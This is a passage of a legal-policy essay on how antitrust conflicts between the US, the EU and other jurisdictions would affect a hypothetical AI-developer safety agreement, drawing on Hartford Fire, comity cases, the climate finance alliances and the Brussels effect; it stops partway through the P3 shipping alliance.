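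Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the majority had defined conflict far too narrowly. Leaving an industry partly free is a policy choice, and another state can frustrate that choice without making it impossible to obey both states' laws. He has a point, because if Congress decided that developers may coordinate a slowdown, an EU prohibition would defeat the statute's purpose even though no developer had to break the statute. But if every permission counted as a conflict, any state could shield its exporters' cartels by legalising them.

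### Could the EU AI Act create a true conflict?

For an AI safety agreement, a true conflict would most likely arise when a safety law requires something that a competition authority or court in another jurisdiction has banned. The EU's AI Act is the obvious candidate for such a law.

Suppose a US court finds that the four developers broke the Sherman Act and orders them to stop coordinating on safety. One of them then discovers that its model has broken into a hospital's computers in Spain. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. It doesn't require the developer to tell the other three, so the developer can obey both the court order and the AI Act by reporting the incident only to the authorities.

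The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks gives much the same result. The Jerusalem Post headline *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* is accurate, because each company has to prove the safety of its own models. If a developer decides a model needs three more months of work, it can delay the release on its own. The US order would only forbid it from making the delay depend on what its rivals do.

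A badly drafted order would be more dangerous. A US court that believed safety was a pretext might order the developers to release the models they had held back. The AI Act allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce serious risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer could release the model in the United States and keep it out of Europe if the US order covered only domestic releases, but it would face a true conflict if the order covered the whole world.

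Information is harder to divide by territory than releases are. Suppose all four developers' models share a weakness, and the Commission tells the developer that found it to warn the others directly, but a US injunction bans all communication among the four about model safety. A warning sent to a rival's Dublin office would reach San Francisco within seconds, so the developer couldn't obey the Commission in Europe without breaching the injunction in the US. It could ask the AI Office to pass on the warning, or ask the US court for an exception. Either would probably agree, but until one did, the developer couldn't obey both orders.

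On a strict reading of *Hartford Fire*, even this might not be a true conflict, because the AI Act's duties depend on offering the model in Europe and the developer could stop selling there. That seems too harsh for a company with €4 billion of yearly sales in Europe, and withdrawing wouldn't deal with the models customers already have. No court has had to decide this point for AI.

None of these examples would save the release or training clause, because the Act sets no common pace.

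### Incompatible remedies

Two authorities can agree that an arrangement is harmful and still ask for different changes. Suppose the Commission accepts the testing clause on condition that the four developers share their test results with every smaller rival in Europe, but a US court, worried about coordination, orders them not to share results with any competitor. The developers could not comply with both.

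The problem usually has a technical solution. If each of the four developers published its own results, the European rivals would get what they needed and the four would have no private channel. The developers would have to check that both the Commission and the court accepted this. They would do better to raise it while the second authority was still drafting its remedy, because changing a final order takes much longer.

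Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard shows how a company can satisfy two authorities that disagree by acting differently in each jurisdiction. In April 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority rejected Microsoft's offer to license Activision's games to rival streaming services and blocked the deal because of concerns about cloud gaming, in which players stream games over the internet. In May the European Commission approved the deal after accepting ten-year licences of that kind. Microsoft then arranged to sell the streaming rights outside the European Economic Area to a French company, Ubisoft, but kept enough rights within the area to honour its promises to the Commission. The UK authority cleared the revised deal in October.

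Model releases, like streaming rights, are easy to separate by country. Conflicting remedies for the training clause would be much harder to reconcile, because training isn't easy to separate this way.

### Weighing interests in US courts

Before *Hartford Fire*, some US courts gave much more weight to comity, or regard for other states' interests. The best-known example is *Timberlane Lumber v. Bank of America* (1976). Timberlane, an Oregon company, wanted to mill timber in Honduras and export it to the United States. It claimed that Bank of America and others had conspired to shut its business down to protect Honduran companies that the bank financed.

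The Ninth Circuit thought that an effect on US trade should not settle the matter. It told the lower court also to ask whether, as a matter of comity and fairness, the United States should assert jurisdiction, and listed seven factors:

1. the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy
2. the parties' nationality and places of business
3. how far each state could secure compliance
4. the importance of the effects on the United States compared with effects elsewhere
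5. whether the parties meant to harm US trade
6. whether that harm was foreseeable
7. how much of the conduct took place in the United States compared with abroad

The lower court dismissed the case after applying them, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1984.

The four developers would like an EU court to use this list. All four are American, signed in San Francisco and do most of their training in the United States, and Europe accounts for a tenth of their sales. Other factors count against them. The delay in Europe was easy to foresee, they have 80% of the market there, and the Commission can fine them effectively because they have European customers and assets. The first factor would also help them less than they might hope, because US officials have publicly opposed an exemption. A judge could reasonably decide either way, which is one of the problems with the test.

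Judges also have to weigh their own country's interests against another country's. In the 1984 *Laker Airways* litigation, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. doubted that they could do this neutrally. *Hartford Fire* later made much of this weighing unnecessary, because the majority saw no need to consider the other factors once it had found no true conflict.

Comity took a different form in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004). A worldwide cartel, separate from the Chinese vitamin C cartel, had fixed vitamin prices, and buyers in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued in the United States for losses on purchases made abroad. Several governments, including those of Canada, Germany and Japan, warned that triple damages for foreign buyers would discourage companies from confessing to their own authorities. The Supreme Court held that US antitrust law doesn't cover foreign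 injuries independent of the cartel's effects in the United States. Justice Breyer asked why American law should replace another country's decision about how to protect its own customers.

The Court also rejected weighing interests case by case as too complex to work, and used comity to interpret the statute. That makes the limit much more predictable than the *Timberlane* list.

*Empagran* would protect the four developers from some claims. If the release clause cost European customers €500 million, an American court with jurisdiction over those losses could award triple that amount, €1.5 billion. But the bank in Frankfurt bought its model and suffered its loss in Europe, so it would normally have to sue there. The bank might argue that the clause could delay models in Europe only because it also delayed them in the United States. When the *Empagran* buyers made a similar argument about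 vitamin prices, the court that reheard their case in 2005 required a more direct causal link. *Empagran* would not protect the developers from the *Buist* subscribers, whose alleged losses are in the United States, or from the Commission.

### How EU courts treat the objection

Gencor, a South African mining company, objected on comity grounds to the Commission's ban on its platinum merger. The General Court rejected the objection with much the same reasoning as *Hartford Fire*. South Africa had allowed the merger but hadn't required it, so the companies could comply with both authorities by staying separate.

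The court also considered whether the ban had interfered with South Africa's interests. The South African government had told the Commission in a letter that it didn't wish to contest EU policy but would prefer action against particular cases of collusion if they arose. The court found that neither Gencor nor the government had shown how the ban would harm the country's vital economic interests. A stronger objection might therefore succeed. The letter was fairly general, and a government that wanted to protect an AI safety agreement would need to explain much more precisely what it stood to lose.

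Intel later argued unsuccessfully that the qualified effects test would bring the Commission into conflict with other authorities and expose companies to double punishment. Ortiz Blanco and Azofra Parrondo (2017), in *The Intel Case*, accepted the test in principle but considered the risk real and warned the Commission against assuming global jurisdiction in practice.

Companies risk being punished twice for the same agreement. In 2006, in appeals over a cartel in graphite electrodes, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission didn't have to reduce its fines to account for penalties the United States had already imposed on the same companies. If the US and EU authorities each fined a developer €1 billion for the same worldwide agreement, the developer might have to pay the full €2 billion.

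### The EU–US cooperation agreements

Authorities also have written arrangements for avoiding disputes. Under a 1991 agreement, the Commission and the US government notify each other of cases that affect the other's important interests, share information and coordinate parallel investigations. The agreement lists factors to consider when interests clash, many of them similar to those in *Timberlane*. France successfully challenged the Commission's power to sign it, so the EU's Council of Ministers had to approve it in 1995.

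The 1991 agreement contains two kinds of comity. Traditional comity means considering the other side's interests before acting and perhaps holding back. Under positive comity, a side harmed by conduct in the other's territory can ask the other side to act against that conduct. A 1998 agreement added a presumption that the requesting authority will suspend its own case if the conduct doesn't directly and substantially affect its consumers, or if the conduct occurs mainly in the other side's territory and is aimed mainly at that territory. The 1998 agreement doesn't cover mergers.

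The first formal request came in 1997, when the Justice Department asked the Commission to look into whether European airlines were disadvantaging Sabre, an American booking system. The Commission took up the case against Air France and closed it in 2000 after the airline promised to treat Sabre fairly. Formal requests have been very rare since.

Positive comity is a poor fit for the four-developer agreement. The Commission could ask the Justice Department to act against the release clause, but the department would apply US law and would have nothing to enforce if Congress had exempted the clause. The 1998 presumption would not require the Commission to wait either, because the clause directly affects European customers. Neither comity agreement gives companies a right to deference, and both leave each side's competition law unchanged.

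The European Commission has also signed a cooperation agreement with the UK, the first devoted to competition since Brexit. It should help the Commission and the UK authority coordinate if both investigate the developers. Coordination could reduce the risk of incompatible remedies, but would make it harder for the developers to give the two authorities different accounts of the same clause.

### Boeing and General Electric

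Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas in 1997 was the first serious test of the 1991 agreement. The two American companies made nearly all their aircraft in the United States. The FTC cleared the deal without conditions on 1 July, but the Commission was worried about Boeing's dominance in large passenger jets, especially its twenty-year contracts as sole supplier to three US airlines. American officials told the Commission that a ban could harm US defence interests, and there was public talk of trade retaliation.

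On 30 July the Commission approved the merger after Boeing promised, among other things, not to enforce the exclusive contracts. The Commission had confined its case to civil aircraft and said that it had taken the American concerns into account as far as EU law allowed. This may be the best evidence that comity can influence an outcome. But the threat of a trade dispute may also have influenced this one, and Boeing still had to stop enforcing exclusive contracts that the FTC had not required it to change.

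In 2001, US and EU authorities reached opposite decisions on General Electric's attempt to buy Honeywell for about $42 billion. The US Justice Department accepted the deal with a few changes, mainly the sale of Honeywell's helicopter engine business. The European Commission prohibited the deal in July, largely because it expected the merged company to offer engines and aircraft electronics in packages that rivals couldn't match. US officials accused the Commission of protecting competitors instead of competition. In 2005, more than four years after the companies had given up, the General Court rejected the reasoning about packages but upheld the ban on other grounds.

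The two authorities worked together closely on the Honeywell case, but communication could not resolve their disagreement because they made different predictions about the same market. Authorities could disagree about the training clause for the same reason. One might predict that slower training would prevent disasters, and another that it would mainly protect market leaders.

### How much comity restrains authorities

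Supporters of comity can say that public disputes give a misleading picture, because an authority that leaves a case to another country doesn't produce a judgment. The 2021 ruling for the Chinese vitamin C makers shows that comity can still end a US case, though only after the court found a true conflict. *Empagran* has probably kept many foreign claims out of American courts.

No EU court appears to have annulled a competition decision because of comity. The Commission acted against mergers by Gencor and General Electric that the companies' home authorities had accepted, and it obtained concessions from Boeing against the wishes of the US government. China similarly stopped the P3 shipping alliance. Comity seems to affect how an authority investigates, what remedy it chooses and how it explains its decision much more often than whether it acts.

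Political tension between the US and the EU adds a further difficulty in 2026. MLex reports that the FTC's chair repeated his view that the European Commission discriminates against US interests, while Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, presented big technology companies' compliance with EU rules as a test of the rule of law. A US protest could make the Commission wary of retaliation, but it could also make it reluctant to appear to give in.

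The Commission would have reason to defer to the United States only if US officials protested against its intervention. South Africa's government at least wrote a letter about the Gencor merger. If US officials regard a pacing agreement as a way for leading AI companies to shield themselves from competition, the Commission has no American interest to defer to.

### Blocking laws

Some states have passed blocking laws, which forbid people to comply with certain foreign laws or orders. These laws can't settle a disagreement in a company's favour, because a company that obeys the blocking law still faces the foreign penalty. A blocking law may even create a true conflict where the company could previously have obeyed both authorities.

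**EU Regulation 2271/96** prohibits European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The annex lists US sanctions laws, chiefly on Cuba and Iran, and no competition laws. The Regulation therefore wouldn't protect a developer from a Sherman Act judgment, and it doesn't block Article 101, which is itself EU law.

Parliament passed the UK's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 partly in response to US antitrust cases. Ministers can forbid people in the UK to obey foreign trade measures that threaten British trading interests. They used this power in 1983 to forbid British Airways and British Caledonian to comply with US antitrust measures in the *Laker* dispute. British courts also can't enforce foreign judgments for multiple damages, and some defendants can sue in the UK to recover the part that exceeds the claimant's actual loss.

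Suppose the *Buist* plaintiffs won $100 million in damages from a British company, tripled to $300 million. The company could claim back $200 million in a British court, but it would have to collect it from American subscribers, who probably have no property in the UK. A US developer with its main place of business in California couldn't use this right. The Act would be most useful to a British company that kept its assets out of the United States, and it gives no protection against the CMA.

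China's Commerce Ministry issued rules in 2021 on foreign measures that apply extraterritorially and wrongly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries. The ministry can order companies not to comply with such measures, and those that suffer losses can sue in China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed the same year and expanded on in government regulations in 2025, targets discriminatory measures against China. An EU order against the release clause would hardly fit either, because it would leave the Hangzhou developer free to sell its models sooner. The Chinese government could interpret its rules more broadly if it wanted to protect an international safety agreement. The developer could then show the Commission a government order, but it would still have to prove that the order left it no choice.

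China's Data Security Law could cause trouble earlier in a case, because it forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If the Commission asked the Hangzhou developer for its training plans, the developer might face a European fine for withholding them or a Chinese penalty for handing them over. Foreign courts don't necessarily accept such a law as an excuse. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that a French blocking statute did not prevent American judges from ordering a French aircraft maker to produce documents.

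## Judging the risk when no court has ruled: the climate finance alliances

Companies usually have to decide whether to stay in an agreement long before a court rules on it. Insurers, banks and asset managers faced that decision between 2022 and 2025, when US officials accused their climate alliances of breaking antitrust law. Two of the three main alliances closed and the third suspended its work for a year, although no court had found any of them unlawful.

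The United Nations backed all three alliances, which started in 2020 and 2021. Members promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions linked to their insurance policies, loans or investments to net zero by 2050, meaning that removals from the atmosphere would balance any remaining emissions.

### The insurers leave

Eight European companies founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance. *Munich Re quits Net-Zero Insurance Alliance* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that by March 2023 the alliance had 30 members, which collected about 15% of the world's insurance premiums. No US insurer joined, according to Rives and Barrett (2023). In January 2023 the alliance gave members six months to set emissions targets, but each insurer could choose its own target and how to meet it.

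Munich Re, the world's largest reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), left on 31 March. It said it wanted to avoid "material antitrust risks", given how much of the insurance market the members represented. Zurich left five days later. Furness reported for Reuters that Zurich denied any link with Munich Re's exit and would not comment on antitrust. Hannover Re also left.

On 15 May the attorneys-general of 23 Republican-run US states wrote to the alliance's 28 members. They demanded documents and raised the possibility of an illegal boycott of carbon-intensive industries. They also cited state laws that stop insurers from changing their terms for reasons unrelated to risk. The alliance's rules included a promise to obey antitrust law, but the attorneys-general called such disclaimers "meaningless" (Kentucky Attorney General, 2023). They were mostly right, because a disclaimer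 doesn't change what the parties have agreed to do.

The attorneys-general also used Munich Re's exit as evidence that membership was a problem, according to a press release from the Utah Attorney General (2023). A company that leaves an agreement citing legal risk makes it harder for the others to stay.

Swiss Re left a week after the letter. AXA, which chaired the alliance, soon followed, as did Allianz, SCOR and Japan's Tokio Marine. *Breakup of Insurers' Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears* (Wilkes, 2023) counts 12 departures between 15 May and 2 June. Only two of the eight founders, Aviva and Generali, remained. Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose* reports that the alliance was down to 11 members at the last count. The UN closed it on 25 April 2024.

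The UN replaced the alliance with a forum of 19 insurers, chaired by the UN official Butch Bacani. Munich Re, Swiss Re, AXA, Allianz and Zurich did not join. UNEP FI's *New UN multistakeholder forum to drive progress on the insurance transition* (2024) lists 16 insurance supervisors as advisers, including those of the EU, Germany, France, the Netherlands and the UK. Dyson (2024) reports that Bacani considered the old alliance lawful but the new forum "even safer". Bacani also wanted to move from self-regulation towards having supervisors write net-zero practices into their rules. Amodei's plan changed similarly between September and November 2026, from coordination among companies to legislation.

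### The banks hold out until an election

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). State attorneys-general had been threatening its members too, but by June 2023 not many had left. Wilkes's sources explained that US states are the main regulators of insurers, whereas large banks and asset managers answer mainly to federal regulators. An attorney-general's letter was therefore more frightening for an insurer.

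Banks objected when the promises became stricter. In June 2022 a UN campaign, which approved the alliances' membership criteria, announced that members would have to restrict support for certain fossil fuel projects within a year. By September several US banks had warned that they might leave because of antitrust concerns. The campaign softened the rule, conceding that "there may be cause for legal concern", and the banks stayed.

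Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance on 6 December, and the rest of the six largest US banks had followed by 7 January 2025. The biggest Canadian banks left that month and several Japanese banks in March. In April the alliance dropped its requirement that members align their lending with a limit of 1.5°C of warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The remaining members voted to end the alliance, and it closed on 3 October 2025.

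### The asset managers regroup

Vanguard left the third alliance, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM), in December 2022, saying it wanted to make clear that it "speaks independently". BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left on 9 January 2025. SDG News reports that BlackRock cited confusion about its practices and legal inquiries from public officials.

NZAM had more than 325 signatories at the time. Four days later it suspended its activities and removed the list of signatories and their commitment statement from its website, as Ropes & Gray's *NZAM Updates Signatory Requirements* describes. In October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050. Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) quotes NZAM's explanation that the change reflected "jurisdictional realities".

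NZAM relaunched on 25 February 2026 with more than 250 signatories, which set their own targets and report on them each year. BlackRock did not return. Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026) notes that two American companies, T. Rowe Price and Wellington, signed through their European and UK entities.

### Accusations in Congress

The accusations against the alliances rested on three theories. Insurers or banks might be jointly boycotting oil and coal companies, investors might be jointly pressing those companies to produce less, or coal producers might learn their rivals' planned output from the climate disclosures that investors demanded.

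House Republicans pursued the first two. In June 2024 the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report accusing a "climate cartel" of financial companies and activists of colluding to force businesses to cut emissions. In December the committee wrote to more than 60 US asset managers about their membership of NZAM, and BlackRock left three weeks later. The closure of the banking alliance also followed allegations by US lawmakers that membership broke antitrust rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). A congressional committee can demand documents and embarrass a company, but it can't rule on whether the company broke the law.

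### Texas v. BlackRock

Texas and ten other states took the theories about coal output to court on 27 November 2024, when they sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. Two more states joined in January 2025. The three investors together owned about 25% to 34% of each of seven US coal companies and smaller stakes in two others. The states claimed that the investors had agreed to use these holdings to make the companies mine less.

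The states relied on section 1 of the Sherman Act and on section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans holding or using shares in a way that may substantially reduce competition. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the states.

On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle allowed the antitrust claims to continue. At this stage a judge has to assume the states' allegations are true, so the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) decides only whether they have a plausible case.

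Kernodle found enough circumstantial evidence of an agreement, though he called it "a close call". BlackRock and Vanguard had joined NZAM on the same day, and State Street joined a few weeks later. All three had made similar public statements and had voted their shares or lobbied coal executives accordingly. He also thought their shared moral belief in fighting climate change gave them a motive to conspire. He did not accept that joining NZAM was direct evidence of a conspiracy, reasoning that a company that signs such a pledge makes a commitment to the public but not necessarily to the other signatories.

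To show harm, the states cited a 25.5% rise in the price of thermal coal, the kind burned in power stations, and a 19.2% fall in the companies' output of it between 2019 and 2022. The investors replied that coal had been declining for decades. Kernodle left that argument for later, but he noted that a long decline didn't explain why the companies had failed to produce more when prices rose.

Some of the evidence looks weaker on inspection. Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) points out that the states quoted an NZAM document as an instruction for members to stop supporting coal expansion immediately. This was one of five approaches members could choose from, and another was to phase out coal investments with no fixed date. The post comes from supporters of climate action, but its objection concerns the document's wording, and the investors can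 raise it in court.

Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied acting unlawfully but agreed to pay the states $29.5 million, which is very little for a company that manages more than $10 trillion. More importantly, it promised for five years not to press companies to cut carbon emissions, and not to participate in organisations that require members to make climate commitments, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*.

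BlackRock and State Street are still defending the case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to remove the claims based on higher electricity bills, arguing that electricity buyers are too distant from the coal market, as Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* reports. The states opposed the request in April, and no ruling on it appears to have been published by early December 2026. The parties will exchange evidence until the end of 2027, so a trial is probably some way off.

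### Why European guidance did not keep European companies in

European insurers were leaving their climate alliance just as their own authorities were becoming more receptive to sustainability agreements between competitors. AXA and Allianz left in the last week of May 2023. On 1 June the European Commission adopted guidance which, according to Rives and Barrett, made clear that rivals can work together on sustainability without necessarily breaking competition law. The UK's competition authority published its own guidance on environmental agreements that October.

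The guidance could not protect insurers from the threat in Utah's letter, because a European authority's tolerance doesn't bind a US state, for the same reason that a US antitrust waiver doesn't bind the Commission. Most of the insurers that left, including AXA, Tokio Marine and Spain's Mapfre, had large US businesses. Aviva and the Dutch insurer Achmea, which have little business there, said they would stay. The threat was effective because it came from states that could sue the companies and regulated their US subsidiaries.

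Exposure to the United States doesn't explain every exit. Wilkes reports that companies with tiny US businesses also left, which unnerved the remaining members even though lawyers had assured insurers that they weren't breaking US law. These companies may have left because an alliance without AXA, Allianz and Munich Re was no longer worth much trouble.

European law had not cleared the alliances. The guidance did not approve any of them, and Ronan Scanlan, a competition lawyer and former UK official, told Rives and Barrett that a collective boycott is a problem "in any jurisdiction". Munich Re, a German company, did not mention the US attorneys-general when it left, so it may have been worried about European law as well.

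### Were they really afraid of antitrust law?

Companies have a reason to blame legal advice for a decision that would otherwise look bad. Members might have left the alliances because they feared political retaliation, were losing public contracts, saw more profit in fossil fuels or no longer wanted to keep their promises.

**Political retaliation** fits the banks' departures best. They stayed through two years of threats from state officials and left within weeks of a presidential election. But Texas sued the asset managers nine days before Goldman Sachs left, so the timing doesn't show whether the banks feared the new administration or a lawsuit. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) attributes the first departures to concern about antitrust suits and says departures accelerated after Trump took office. Federal politics explains the insurers' departures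 much less well, because they left while Joe Biden was president and his antitrust officials had taken no position on the alliances.

**The loss of public contracts** may have influenced BlackRock's decision to leave NZAM. A 2021 Texas law barred state bodies from contracting with companies that boycott fossil fuels, and Texas put BlackRock on its blacklist in 2022. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that the company came off the list in the summer of 2025, about six months after it left NZAM. But BlackRock stayed in NZAM for more than two years while on the list, which suggests that losing the contracts was not enough on its own to make it leave. A federal judge struck down the law as a violation of free speech in February 2026, after BlackRock had left.

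If **changed commercial interests** had been the main reason, companies would have abandoned their own climate targets as well. Wells Fargo did, but Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* found that the other five largest US banks had kept theirs. SCOR announced new limits on insuring gas fields on the day it left the insurance alliance. A company that feared antitrust law would drop collective targets but keep its own, because the law doesn't prohibit independent decisions. This is only moderate evidence of such fear, because a target that nobody else checks is easy to keep.

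Some insurers may have left to avoid **unwanted commitments**, since their alliance's deadline for setting targets fell about two months after the attorneys-general wrote. This explains the banks' exits less well, because HSBC, Barclays and UBS left after their alliance had relaxed its main requirement.

The best evidence that competition law mattered comes from a fourth alliance, for pension funds and other asset owners. Munich Re and Allianz belonged to both this alliance and the insurance one, and the attorneys-general's letter named both alliances. In 2023 the two companies left the insurance alliance but stayed in the asset owners' alliance. Munich Re said the antitrust risk there was "significantly lower" because the members held a smaller share of the world's assets. A company that only wanted to placate Republican politicians, or to escape its climate promises, would probably have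 left both. The asset owners' alliance was still active in April 2026.

The insurers' exits are good evidence that a legal threat can break up an agreement before any court has ruled. The banks' exits show that such a threat is much more effective when the government changes, though it is hard to say how many banks would have left because of antitrust law alone.

### How far this applies to AI developers

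The alliances are arguably a precedent because an AI safety agreement would face the same kind of uncertainty. The insurers left despite legal advice that their agreement was probably lawful, and a developer might do the same. However, the four-developer agreement differs from the alliances in several ways, most of which make it more vulnerable.

**The restraint is more direct.** Kernodle declined to condemn the coal arrangement outright because it involved investors pressing companies in another industry. He contrasted it with competitors agreeing to cut output in their own industry, which is automatically illegal. The release and training clauses are much closer to the second kind. The developers could reply that courts have little experience of AI slowdowns, since Kernodle was cautious partly because courts had little experience of arrangements like the coal one. But the coal arrangement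 was new because investors were restraining companies in another industry. Its environmental purpose did not help the investors, and a safety purpose might not help the developers.

The testing clause carries less legal risk than the release clause. Kernodle distinguished the climate alliances from a trade association that certified products for quality, because manufacturers could still sell uncertified products. The testing clause leaves developers the same freedom, but the release clause removes it.

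**The evidence of an agreement is stronger** because the four developers have signed a contract with one another. Nobody would need to infer an agreement from the dates they joined a group. The Texas ruling has more mixed implications for real commitments such as those made in Seoul. It supports the argument that a public pledge isn't automatically a promise to competitors, which would also help the defendants in *Buist*. But the court treated a shared moral conviction as a reason to suspect collusion, and AI executives have been very open about theirs.

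**The AI agreement has fewer parties.** Munich Re was worried about an alliance with 15% of world premiums, while the four developers have 80% of the EU market. The insurance alliance lasted for a while after its first three members left. The four-developer agreement might not survive one exit, because a developer that left could train faster and launch sooner while the other three were still holding back. An insurer that left gained much less over its rivals. A threatening letter would therefore give a developer a respectable reason to leave an agreement it was already tempted to leave.

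The insurers were mostly European and feared action by US states. The four developers are American, so the nearest equivalent would be a warning from EU or UK authorities. That might worry them less, because the EU accounts for a tenth of their sales, whereas many of the departing insurers earned a significant share of their premiums in the United States. The developers also face legal threats at home, and the insurers' experience suggests they would take those seriously.

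**A company can leave quickly, but some effects of having joined remain.** Swiss Re left its alliance with immediate effect, and a developer could stop complying with the release clause almost as quickly. Recovering from the training clause would take longer, because a company that had ordered fewer chips for two years would have to wait for new ones. Leaving also doesn't remove liability for past conduct. Vanguard left NZAM in December 2022, and the states still sued it almost two years later.

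**Different people would sue.** The climate cases came from Republican states, several of which produce coal, on behalf of residents who pay for energy. An AI slowdown would affect subscribers, companies that build products on the models and smaller developers. Its political opponents are harder to predict. Attorneys-general from both parties have pressed AI companies to make their products safer, particularly for children, so they might hesitate to attack a safety agreement. But a state that wants investment in data centres would have reason to object to a training clause. Bernd links BlackRock's return to favour in Texas to its spending on data centres and the gas plants that power them.

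T. Rowe Price and Wellington joined NZAM only through their European and UK entities. A developer could similarly apply the release clause only in countries whose authorities tolerated it, but it couldn't apply the training clause country by country.

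## Finding the regime that sets the practical limit

No competition authority has to defer to another, so a company that operates worldwide often ends up following the strictest law that covers it. For an AI safety agreement, the claim is that conduct the parties can't divide by territory is legally safe only if every competition law that covers it permits it. The strictest of those laws then sets the limit everywhere, even if other countries would allow much more.

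The claim has four premises:

1. **Jurisdiction:** the law covers the conduct.
2. **Willingness to enforce:** an authority or a private claimant would actually bring a case.
3. **Reach:** the company has sales, assets or staff in the territory, so the authority can make it pay or obey.
4. **No severability:** the company can't do one thing in one territory and something else in another. Severable conduct is conduct that a company can limit to some territories, such as releasing a model in Japan but not in France.

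If the second or third premise fails, the conduct is still illegal, but the company may decide to take the risk. If the fourth fails, the company can obey the strict law locally and continue the conduct elsewhere.

There may also be no single strictest regime, because one law may be strict about tests and another about information. If the EU allowed the common safety test but not the incident reports, and the United States allowed the reports but not the test, the four developers could do neither without legal risk.

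### The Brussels effect

In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford explains how one jurisdiction's rules can spread in this way, which she calls the Brussels effect. Companies adapt to strict EU rules to keep their European customers, then find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere.

The Brussels Effect has five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, capable regulators and the political will to set strict rules. It must regulate something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it impossible or too expensive to keep different standards for different markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

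Non-divisibility means the same as a lack of severability. The condition about things that can't move explains why moving a training run from Virginia to Abu Dhabi wouldn't help the four developers, since they can't move the bank in Frankfurt that buys their models.

Bradford's theory fits product rules better than competition law. Dow Chemical made all its production comply with EU chemicals law, partly because running a single production process is cheaper. The four developers would save nothing comparable by applying Article 101 worldwide. They would drop a clause everywhere only if they couldn't keep it outside Europe or if it was no longer worth keeping there.

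Some critics accuse the EU of regulatory imperialism, or of using competition cases to protect European companies. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, replies that the main winners are usually other US companies, including those that complained to the Commission. These critics object to the EU having so much influence, but they don't dispute that it has it.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner poses a more direct challenge, arguing that rival standards emerge when great powers disagree. Bradford answers that the stricter regulator prevails wherever the five conditions hold. But in one of the article's own examples, the stricter regulator later gave way. The EU had required foreign airlines to buy emission permits for entire flights to Europe, although only 9% of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occur in EU airspace. An airline can't easily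 divide a flight, so the rule looked like a good candidate for the Brussels effect. The United States, China and other governments objected, and since 2012 the EU has exempted most intercontinental flights.

The four developers could hope for a similar retreat only if the US government supported them, and in 2026 US officials were mostly hostile to an exemption.

### Dividing the four clauses by territory

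**The release clause** can be applied in some markets and not others when customers reach a model through a subscription or an API. Bradford's example is DVDs, whose region codes let distributors set different release dates for different markets. AI developers also vary release dates by market. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July.

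Leaving the EU out of the release clause would reverse that order. The Frankfurt bank could buy a model in March while American customers waited until June for the evaluator. This would largely solve the problem under EU law but would defeat much of the clause's purpose, because a customer in Frankfurt could use the model to break into a hospital's computers in Ohio.

Open-weight models are not severable at all. Once a developer publishes the weights in one country, people elsewhere can copy them within hours.

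**The training clause** applies everywhere or nowhere, because it limits the model that every customer receives. Training a second, larger model just for Europe would itself exceed the limit. If the parties restricted the limit to data centres in the United States, each of them could train abroad, and the clause would slow AI down only to the extent that chips and electricity were scarce elsewhere.

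**The testing clause** is also hard to divide by market, because a developer tests a model once and uses the result everywhere. There is little reason to divide it unless an authority objects to the test.

The incident clause is easier to divide by content than by territory. If the developers kept reports from their European staff, those staff would miss the warnings. Removing launch dates and unreleased capabilities from the reports would address the main objection in every country.

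### Writing the EU out of the contract

Even if the contract states that it "does not apply in the European Union", EU jurisdiction depends on how it affects European customers.

The exclusion works for the release clause if each developer independently chooses its own launch dates in Europe. The parties would then not be implementing the clause there, and it would have little foreseeable effect there. But launching everywhere on the same day is simpler, so all four might still keep European customers waiting until June. An understanding that nobody would use the exclusion would be an agreement covering Europe. A developer that decided alone to launch worldwide in June would have done nothing wrong, but if its three rivals did the same, it would need records to prove that it had decided alone.

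The exclusion changes almost nothing for the training clause, because European customers would still get weaker models whatever territory the contract named. The wording might even help the Commission by suggesting that the parties had foreseen an effect in Europe.

The parties would also have to exclude the UK, South Korea, Japan, India and any other country that claims jurisdiction over foreign conduct with domestic effects. A release clause with all those exclusions would cover little more than the United States.

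### The P3 shipping alliance

The clearest precedent for the strictest-regime claim comes from shipping. In June 2013 the world's three largest container lines, Maersk of Denmark, MSC of Switzerland and CMA CGM of France, announced an alliance called the P3 Network. They planned to run 255 ships together on routes linking Asia, Europe and North America, while keeping their sales and marketing separate. Skadden's *Navigating Chinese Merger Control* (2014), a law firm's account of the case, records three different outcomes:

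- **United States:** on 24 March 2014 the Federal Maritime Commission approved the alliance, although one commissioner called it "in effect a merger" of the three lines.
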